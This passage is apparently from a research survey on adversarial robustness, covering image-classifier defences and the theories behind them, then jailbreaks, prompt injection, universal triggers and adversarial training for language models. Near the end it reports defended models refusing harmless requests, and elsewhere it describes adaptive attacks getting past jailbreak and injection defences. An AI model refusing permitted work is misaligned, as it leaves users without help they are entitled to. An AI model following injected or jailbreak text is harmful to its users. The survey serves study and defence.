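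If people classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full altered test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. This figure does not measure human robust accuracy, because the attacker targeted the network and nobody searched for the changes that would most confuse a person. The agreement with the ceiling may also be partly due to chance, given three participants and a long extrapolation. The invalid images are a firmer finding, because they show that a change of 8/255 can alter what a CIFAR-10 picture depicts.

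### The best scores in 2026

The table lists the highest robust accuracies on RobustBench, from copies of its rankings saved in April and May 2026. The last column shows the best clean accuracy recorded in *VanillaBench* for any ordinary model.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
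| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 91.00% |

Some of the gap in clean accuracy arises because the ordinary models have better designs. *VanillaBench* also compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same design, where these are available. In those comparisons, the average loss in clean accuracy is 7.9 points for L-infinity models on CIFAR-10, 4.0 for L2 models on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

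The computation required is harder to justify for everyday use. Training the record-setting CIFAR-10 model took over 10²¹ operations, more than a fortieth of Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for Llama 7B, a language model with 6.7 billion weights. The resulting model classifies images of 32 by 32 pixels, and an attacker can still fool it on a quarter of them.

The CIFAR-10 record also dates from 2024. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a network that someone else has already trained, raised the record holder's AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack using BPDA then lowered it to 73.10%, below the original network's score. RobustBench records the same reversal for two other networks with MeanSparse, one of them in its CIFAR-100 ranking. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, still ranks MeanSparse first at 75.28%.

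The rankings also omit some strong models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a large vision transformer trained on a huge collection of web images beat the previous ImageNet record for L-infinity robustness by 11.4 points. The 2026 ImageNet table has no entry near that level.

### Proof by bounds

These scores could fall if someone finds a better attack. Certified robustness removes that doubt by proving that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. The Lipschitz bounds of 2013 were an early attempt, but they were far too loose to be useful. Interval bound propagation instead starts from a particular image and calculates the range of values each unit can take.

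For example, a unit might compute 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5 and replace negative results with zero. Its input is (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), and the attacker can change each value by up to 0.1.

1. The inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. For the lowest possible sum, take the low end where the weight is positive and the high end where it is negative: 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.2.
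3. For the highest, do the opposite: 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0.
4. After replacing negative values with zero, the unit's output lies between 0 and 1.0.

The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs and repeats the calculation. After the last layer, the image is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class. If the model had only this one unit and its answer depended on the sign of the sum, a budget of 0.1 would give no certificate because the range includes zero. A budget of 0.05 would give a range of 0.1 to 0.7, which proves that the answer cannot change.

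The ranges grow too wide in deep networks because the method treats each unit as if it could vary independently. Suppose two units always have the same output, between 0 and 1, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculated range runs from −1 to 1. Certification therefore usually fails on ordinary networks, even for images whose classification no attack can change. Researchers get around this by including the bounds in the training loss, so the network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow. This restricts what the network can learn and lowers its clean accuracy.

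Exact methods avoid loose ranges by searching all the cases, but they take much more computation. Wong and colleagues used one to check small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The calculation took too long at ε = 0.3 and for networks trained on larger datasets.

### Proof by adding noise

Randomized smoothing works with a network of any design, because it uses only the network's answers. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common class has probability p, no change with an L2 norm below

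R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. (This version counts all the remaining probability as belonging to one rival class. If the rival's probability is known to be lower, the radius is larger.)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. The formula holds because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. An attacker who moves the image by a distance d shifts all its noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the top class's probability falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). For d = 0.3 that is Φ(0.68), or 75%, so the prediction doesn't change. At d = 0.64 it falls to 50%, and another class could replace the top class.

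Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, a limit that holds with 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius shrinks to 0.56. The certificate is therefore statistical, with a small known chance of error. Sampling also multiplies the computation for each prediction by hundreds or thousands. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it hides details the network needs, so p falls.

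### Certified and measured accuracy side by side

| Model | Dataset and L-infinity budget | Clean | Under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, PGD training | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% |
| Wong and colleagues, one-step training | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% |
| Trained with bounds (2020) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| Best on RobustBench | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | none |

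In the first three rows, the robustness measured under attack is close to the robustness that has been proven. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with bounds, only about 40 of the 10,000 test images withstand the attack without being proven robust. But this training greatly reduces accuracy. The network misclassifies more than half of ordinary images and does worse under attack than Mądry and colleagues' network. It is the only provably robust entry in the CIFAR-10 ranking, which concentrates on empirical defences, so its score does not indicate the current record for certified models.

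Certified results in L2 look better partly because the budgets are smaller. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, which is a third of a brightness level per pixel value if the change is spread evenly. On the same images, an L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 6.1. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a vision transformer with built-in limits on how much each layer can stretch its input. It reports CIFAR results at an L2 budget of 36/255, or 0.14, and acknowledges that the model is not yet competitive with the leading certified networks.

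### Changes the defender did not plan for

Adversarial training and certificates both depend on a definition of which changes are permitted, and critics object that real attackers need not respect it. The smoothing example above shows how narrow a certificate can be. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an L2 radius of 0.64 covers every L-infinity change below 2.9/255. Brightening the whole image by 5/255 produces a change with an L2 norm of 1.09, which the certificate does not cover.

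*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests networks on images with dense artificial fog, a change that norm-bounded training had not prepared them for. An ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 foggy CIFAR-10 images, while three networks trained against L-infinity attacks correctly classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The fog was not chosen to cause the most errors, so a deliberate attack using fog could lower accuracy further.

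Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, as Croce and colleagues point out, but the method helps on average across the dataset's noise, blur, weather and other distortions. An ordinary network scores 73.46% on the full set, while one trained against L-infinity attacks, with extra training data, scores 82.82%. On the corresponding ImageNet test, however, an adversarially trained network scores 36.09% and a smaller ordinary network scores 39.48%. The leading models on both lists use methods designed for such distortions.

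A second reply is that gains in one norm can carry over to others. Wang's ImageNet model beat earlier records in L-infinity, and also by 14.2 points in L2 and 12.9 in L1. Defenders can also train against several kinds of change at once, though they still have to list the attacks in advance. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* and found that the resulting networks resisted each attack less well than networks trained for that attack alone.

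None of this evidence undermines Carlini and colleagues' defence of norm budgets, that a model which fails this simple test will fail harder ones. The budgets are more doubtful as a training target, because they leave out harmless changes such as a slight brightening and, as Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images show, allow changes that turn one object into another. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks to produce only images that still match their labels. Enforcing that automatically would require a program that recognises objects in altered images as reliably as a person does, which robust classifiers cannot yet do.

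## Why adversarial examples exist: explanations since 2016

An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for three findings. First, changes too small for a person to notice alter a network's output, although much larger random noise usually doesn't. Second, many changes that fool one model also fool others, which is known as transfer. Third, adversarial training makes networks much harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, in which many tiny changes add up, fits the first finding well but needed an extra hypothesis to explain transfer. Later researchers doubted that it correctly explained the first finding either.

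### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin pointed out that a linear classifier's score can grow with the number of pixels as fast as the attacker's effect on it, so more pixels need not make the attack easier. They enlarged pictures of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of ordinary digits. Fooling them on 99% of digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both. However, enlarging a picture adds hardly any detail, so the test is weak evidence about images that contain more information.

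They also devised a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Half of each image is random noise, and the other half is solid black or white, depending on the class. The SVM learned to ignore the noise, so an attacker could change its answer only by visibly lightening or darkening the solid half. Linearity alone therefore does not make a classifier vulnerable.

Tanay and Griffin argue that real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images and hardly vary in some directions, so the decision boundary can tilt far towards one of those directions without changing the answer for ordinary images. Suppose an image has two features. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second always lies within 0.003 of zero. A classifier with the score x₁ and one with the score x₁ + 100x₂ agree on every ordinary image, because 100x₂ never exceeds 0.3. To move a cat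 with features (1, 0) to the boundary, an attacker has to change the features by 1 for the first classifier but by only 0.01 for the tilted one. Random noise in an image with thousands of pixel values rarely points in the harmful direction.

In their experiments, the tilt came from overfitting. They replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white task with pure noise and trained two SVMs. With regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting every training image exactly, the boundary stayed within 3 degrees of the one halfway between the two average images. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted all the noise images and its boundary tilted by 87 degrees. Barely visible changes then fooled this SVM, and the changes looked like the speckle that fools deep networks.

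Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks have a nonlinear version of this problem, but did not test it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. Transfer is harder to explain this way. If boundaries tilt because of accidents in the training images, they should tilt differently in networks trained on different images. But in the 2013 experiments, enlarged changes often transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

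### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found adversarial examples inside the region that the data occupy, whereas the tilting account places them outside it. Their data were points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point was on made no mistakes on 20 million random points. But an attack that moved points only along their own sphere found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

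Gilmer and colleagues proved that a low error rate is no protection on this dataset. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23.

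On a high-dimensional sphere, even a small set of errors is close to nearly every point, because almost all of the sphere lies near its equator, wherever one places the poles. A set of errors of a given size is furthest from other points when it forms a single cap around a pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap that covers 1% of the surface begins 98% of the way up from the equator's plane to the pole. In 500 dimensions, it begins only about 10% of the way up. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the networks' errors were about as far from other points as this geometry allows.

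The proof assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere, which images are not, and a check on MNIST by Gilmer and colleagues casts doubt on extending the result to real pictures. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of digits but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. A real convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of digits, yet its nearest errors were only 1.3 away, so the geometry of MNIST does not force errors to be that close. Adversarial training is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because it makes image classifiers more robust even as they make more mistakes on ordinary images. The theorem does not explain transfer either, since it guarantees that every imperfect model has errors nearby but not that two models share them.

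### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a training set can be large enough for high ordinary accuracy and still too small for robustness. In a simple version of their model, each of d features averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with Gaussian noise added. If the noise has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4), with a small enough constant, one training example is enough for 99% accuracy. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as ε²√d. No training method can improve on this growth by more than a factor of log d.

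Take 10,000 features and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can simply use one training example of the +1 class as its weights:

1. A new input from that class scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the score almost never falls below zero.
2. The weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4.1. An attacker with ε = 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 20,000, and nearly always wins.
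3. Averaging 25 training examples cuts the noise in the weights to a fifth, and their average absolute value falls to about 1.2. The same attacker now lowers the score by only about 6,000 and nearly always fails.

The sum in step 2 is the same as in the linear account, but this explanation attributes the harmful weights to noise that the classifier had too little data to average out.

Experiments on images are consistent with this. Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified almost all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. On MNIST the gap was small. To explain the difference, they studied data whose features are all exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer of these values removes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that does this first again needs only one example. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or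 white, and adding a similar step to a network gave close to the best known robustness at ε = 0.1.

More data has helped, as the RobustBench scores show, and *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports gains even from unlabeled images. But the most robust CIFAR-10 model is far from fully robust despite its huge training set, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

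### Useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that an attacker often changes patterns that are real clues to the class. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps accuracy, so networks learn both kinds.

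Their main experiment tests whether the non-robust features are enough to classify images:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "frog" for every dog.
3. Change the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the changed image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

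The new training set looks to a person like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

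Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible object gives almost no information about the label, so the network has to learn mainly from the perturbations. With the fixed rule, the visible object is misleading, because a network that learned to call dog shapes "frog" would get nearly every test image wrong. The score of 43.7% means that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real frogs. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful from them.

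Ilyas and colleagues also removed non-robust features from the training data. They started from randomly chosen images and adjusted each one until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of a given training image. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy. When they used an ordinary network for the adjustment, the resulting model was accurate but had almost no robustness.

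On this account, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. It also implies that network designs that learn more from the relabelled images should be easier to fool with examples made on the first network, and the five designs tested followed this pattern.

### The replies of August 2019

The online journal *Distill* published several replies, with answers from Ilyas and colleagues. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations had also carried robust features by training a linear classifier that could use only ten such features. Trained on the random-target images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features explain part of that result. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the ImageNet score. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the share explained by robust features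 is larger than his comparison implies. Trained on the fixed-rule images, his classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so that version of the experiment is better evidence for Ilyas and colleagues' claim.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples without useful features. His attack searches for a change to an image that makes one network choose the target class while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still classify the image correctly. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule for the new labels, such as "frog" for a dog. The "shifted" column counts an answer as correct if it follows this rule.

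| Attack (L-infinity, 8/255) | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after relabelling, correct labels | Accuracy after relabelling, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to call dogs frogs, as a person trained on them would have. The PGD row also supports Ilyas and colleagues less than their own results do, because the network followed the visible object more often than the perturbation. With an L2 budget of 2.5, it followed the perturbation more often, scoring 33.2% on correct labels and 27.3% on shifted ones.

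Nakkiran also trained a network on all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network, trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. When he stopped training early, the network was robust. The result closely resembles Tanay and Griffin's noisy version of their black-and-white task, and again the cause is overfitting.

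Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network trained on unaltered images whose labels are all wrong can still do well on ordinary test images. He considers the relabelling experiment a special case of learning from a model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the same mechanism explains both results. If a model labels a horse on grass "frog" because of the green background, the next model can learn from that label that green goes with frogs.

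Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's examples. They wrote that they had not meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is the only cause. They claimed that fixing a model's faults will not remove adversarial examples while the model still relies on useful features that an attacker can reverse. The experiments support this claim, which is weaker than the title of the 2019 paper. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates adversarial examples that exploit useful features from those that are bugs, and uses "adversarial bugs" for blind spots specific to one set of weights.

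### Features that share directions

A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. Within a layer, a feature such as "has wheels" corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's values. A layer with 500 units can have only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can store many more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images, because few features are active at once.

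An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose one feature's direction overlaps with those of 100 others by 0.05 each. Raising each of the others by 0.1 raises the network's reading of that feature by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though nothing in the image relevant to that feature has changed. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in small artificial networks in 2022.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing superposition affects robustness and whether adversarial training affects superposition. Their small networks had to store up to 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because no method exists for adjusting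 superposition in a full-sized network. They measured superposition indirectly, by how accurately a second network could reconstruct ResNet18's internal values from a few features. The reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained versions, as expected if they had less superposition, but adversarial training may make those values simpler for other reasons.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a task with a known formula for the correct answer and forced the classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They used the weights to predict the most harmful L2 perturbation. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had one dimension per class,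 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples.

Attacks transferred between two networks depending on whether the networks arranged their features alike. Only 5% transferred when the input features were independent, because the arrangement then differed from network to network. The rate was 98% when strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. They measured how each attack affected classes other than its source and target, and compared this with the effect predicted from the output weights. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, enough for each class to have its own. The two-dimensional networks classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly. Ordinary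 CIFAR-10 networks have room for all ten classes in their last layer and are still easy to fool, so overlap between classes in that layer cannot be the main cause. Overlap in earlier layers might be the main cause, but it is much harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but do not conclude that it is necessary.

### Predictions compared

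The explanations are largely compatible, but each makes a prediction that does not follow from the others.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | One step along the gradient is usually enough | True of many ordinary networks, but some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples |
| Boundary tilting | Harmful changes follow directions in which real images hardly vary | Confirmed for overfitted linear SVMs |
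| High-dimensional geometry | Robustness is limited by the ordinary error rate, whatever the model | Proved for spheres, but adversarial training on images goes against it |
| Too little data | Robust accuracy keeps rising with more data after ordinary accuracy has levelled off | Schmidt and colleagues saw this on photographs of house numbers |
| Non-robust features | Perturbations alone can teach a network to classify ordinary images | True of PGD examples, false of Nakkiran's |
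| Superposition | The overlaps between features determine the best attack | Confirmed in small networks, weak in classifiers with room for every class |

The feature account has the best evidence on real images. It fits all three original findings because small changes can reverse non-robust features, different networks learn the same ones, and adversarial training discourages their use. It does not explain why a network represents those features in a way that makes them so easy to reverse, but superposition might.

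The accounts differ on regularisation. Tanay and Griffin found that it reduced tilting in SVMs, though not when they rescaled the pixels first. Stevinson and colleagues found that heavier weight decay compressed a vision transformer's features from 29 dimensions to 6, and that attacks on it then followed the overlaps between features more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79. This correlation measures the pattern of the attacks, not how often they succeed, so it doesn't show whether the extra weight decay made the network easier to fool.

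## The move from image classifiers to language models, from 2019

Attacks on image classifiers depend on small changes to pixel values, which can be as small as 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker uses the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each value. Text cannot be changed this gradually. A language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. An attacker can calculate a gradient for these numbers, but a small step along it almost always produces a list that is not the embedding of any token.

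Suppose a model represents "good" as (1.0, 0.5) and the nearest other word, "fine", as (0.4, 0.9). An FGSM step of 0.1 might turn "good" into (0.9, 0.6), which is still much closer to "good" than to "fine", so converting it back into text undoes the change. Attackers defeated the rounding defence by ignoring the rounding when they calculated slopes. Ignoring the conversion to text in the same way works less well, because "fine" is so far from "good" that the slope at "good" is a poor guide to the loss at "fine". The attacker has to try whole replacements, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens. The attacker also cannot rank the words once, as spammers could against a linear filter, because a word's effect depends on the words around it.

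The size of a change is also harder to measure in text. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that no norm or edit distance captures meaning. Edit distance, the obvious measure for text, is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. "The dose is now safe" and "The dose is not safe" are one letter apart but have opposite meanings. "The doctor prescribed the drug" and "Her physician put her on the medication" mean nearly the same but share only the word "the".

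Deciding whether a language model's answer is wrong often takes judgement as well. People disagree about which chatbot answers are harmful, whereas an image classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon has made a clear mistake. Schwinn and colleagues describe a grey area between a refusal, a willing but incorrect answer and a harmful one.

### Synonym swaps and trigger phrases

Early attacks on neural networks for text mostly avoided the last problem because they targeted classifiers, whose inputs have correct labels. Researchers replaced words with near-synonyms until the classifier's label changed. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) cites BERT-Attack, a 2020 method that used the language model BERT to attack BERT itself. Near-synonyms can still change a text's meaning. In a hotel review, for example, replacing "inexpensive" with "cheap" may turn a description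 into a complaint, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues found short phrases that caused errors when added to almost any input. One test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. For pairs where it does, adding a trigger cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. On a question-answering dataset, another trigger made a model answer 72% of "why" questions with the same violent phrase.

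These triggers are the textual counterpart of universal perturbations. Wallace and colleagues needed full access to one model to find them, but the triggers transferred to other models on every task. The researchers also used them to confirm that SNLI models rely on accidental regularities in the dataset. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' argument that models learn useful clues that an attacker can easily manipulate. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) later produced triggers that read naturally, which makes them harder to detect.

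### Jailbreaks and prompt injection as adversarial examples

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that leads a model to answer a request it should have refused. Prompt injection places instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of its user's instructions. Researchers began to study both as adversarial examples in 2023, when chatbots were already in wide use.

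*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) examined whether chatbots stay harmless when a user searches for the worst possible input. The text attacks available at the time often failed, but a brute-force search found harmful inputs they had missed. A failed attack was therefore no evidence of safety, as testers of image defences had already learned. Models that also accept pictures were easy to attack, because pixel values can still be changed in small steps. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) reported that a single altered image could act as a general jailbreak.

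Much of the older research still applied to language models. Attackers could still search automatically for harmful inputs, although less efficiently. Attacks also still transferred between models. According to Schwinn and colleagues, Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that attacks optimised on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. Adaptive testing remained essential, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

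Attacks on chatbots dropped the perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker may change the original input. Image attacks need this limit because a large enough change to an image alters the correct answer. A chatbot's developer wants no harmful output whatever the input, so an attack does not have to stay close to any original text.

Testers can check an attack on an image classifier by removing the limit on how much it may change the image. If the attack still fails, it must be faulty. This check doesn't work for language models, because attacks on them often fail even without a limit unless people put in considerable work by hand.

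### Adversarial training for language models

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues published R2D2, the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to several attacks. It searched for adversarial text during training, which was very slow. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues avoided this search in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) by changing the embeddings directly. The changed embeddings need not match any real token, so the attacker can take small gradient steps, as in PGD.

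For a harmful request x, the attack looks for a small change δ to the embeddings that makes a chosen harmful answer as likely as possible. Training then adjusts the model's weights to lower

loss = −ln P(refusal | x + δ) + ln P(harmful answer | x + δ) − ln P(good answer | harmless request)

If a model under attack gives the refusal a probability of 20% and the harmful answer 60%, the first two terms add up to 1.61 − 0.51 = 1.10. If training changes the probabilities to 90% and 1%, they add up to 0.11 − 4.61 = −4.50. The second term can fall without limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs. Without the third term, a model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything.

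They called this method CAT. A variant, CAPO, needs no harmless training data because it penalises departures from the model's original behaviour. The table compares the computation, counted in forward or backward passes through the model.

| Method | Passes per adversarial example | Passes in the whole training | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,570 | 165.6 million | 1,568 |
| CAT | 20 | 234,000 | 3.2 |
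| CAPO | 20 | 553,000 | 3.2 |

Robustness to changed embeddings carried over to real text. In a test of only 40 requests, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against the corresponding CAT model. Fine-tuning without attacks did not improve robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under text attacks, but their p-value implies that they compared only four models.

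*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation of why training on altered embeddings can protect against text attacks. In a simplified model, larger embedding changes during training lower the upper limit on the error that text attacks can cause. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues also found that training on short adversarial strings protects against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length.

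Defences often made language models refuse harmless requests. R2D2, for example, refused the request "Tell me a story". Its training data consisted of harmful requests phrased as commands, and it had partly learned to refuse commands instead of harmful content. Standard benchmarks missed this because they tested usefulness without the chat format that the safety tests used.

### Perturbing internal activations

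Latent adversarial training makes adversarial changes to the values a network calculates between its layers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied it to language models of up to 7 billion weights. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) chose changes meant to produce specific harmful answers. They suspected that ordinary fine-tuning suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and that training on more abstract internal features would act on the ability itself.

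The attack used PGD at four layers, with an L2 budget for each. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful of six attacks | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Average of the six | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

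The last column combines two methods, and there is no result for embedding attacks alone on this model, so it is unclear how much the latent attacks contributed. The success rates may also be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic grader counted as successful had failed. On an older model, their method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer computing hours.

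These gains did not hold against newer attacks. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on Llama 3 8B and counted a harmful request as a failure if any of five attacks succeeded. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | At least one attack succeeded | XSTest score |
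|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT (text and embedding attacks) | 77% | 45.6% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 36% | 46.4% |

The strongest attack in the test used prompts that resemble ordinary language. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods prepared models for the worst changes to a small set of requests but covered too little of what people might write. They therefore used another language model to generate more varied training prompts and applied embedding attacks to those. Schmidt and colleagues similarly found that robustness needs more data. The comparison with earlier methods favours the new method, though, because its training prompts came from the same technique as the strongest attack.

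Every method in the table lowered the XSTest score by about 20 points. *CHASE* (2026), which trains a model against an attacker that also learns, has a similar drawback. Its model refuses more than 70% of harmless prompts that involve figurative language or are framed as games or stories. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) notes that latent adversarial training needs extensive fine-tuning on harmless data to keep the model useful.

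A model that refuses more requests is not necessarily safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata, for example, refused 40.7% of harmless requests but complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

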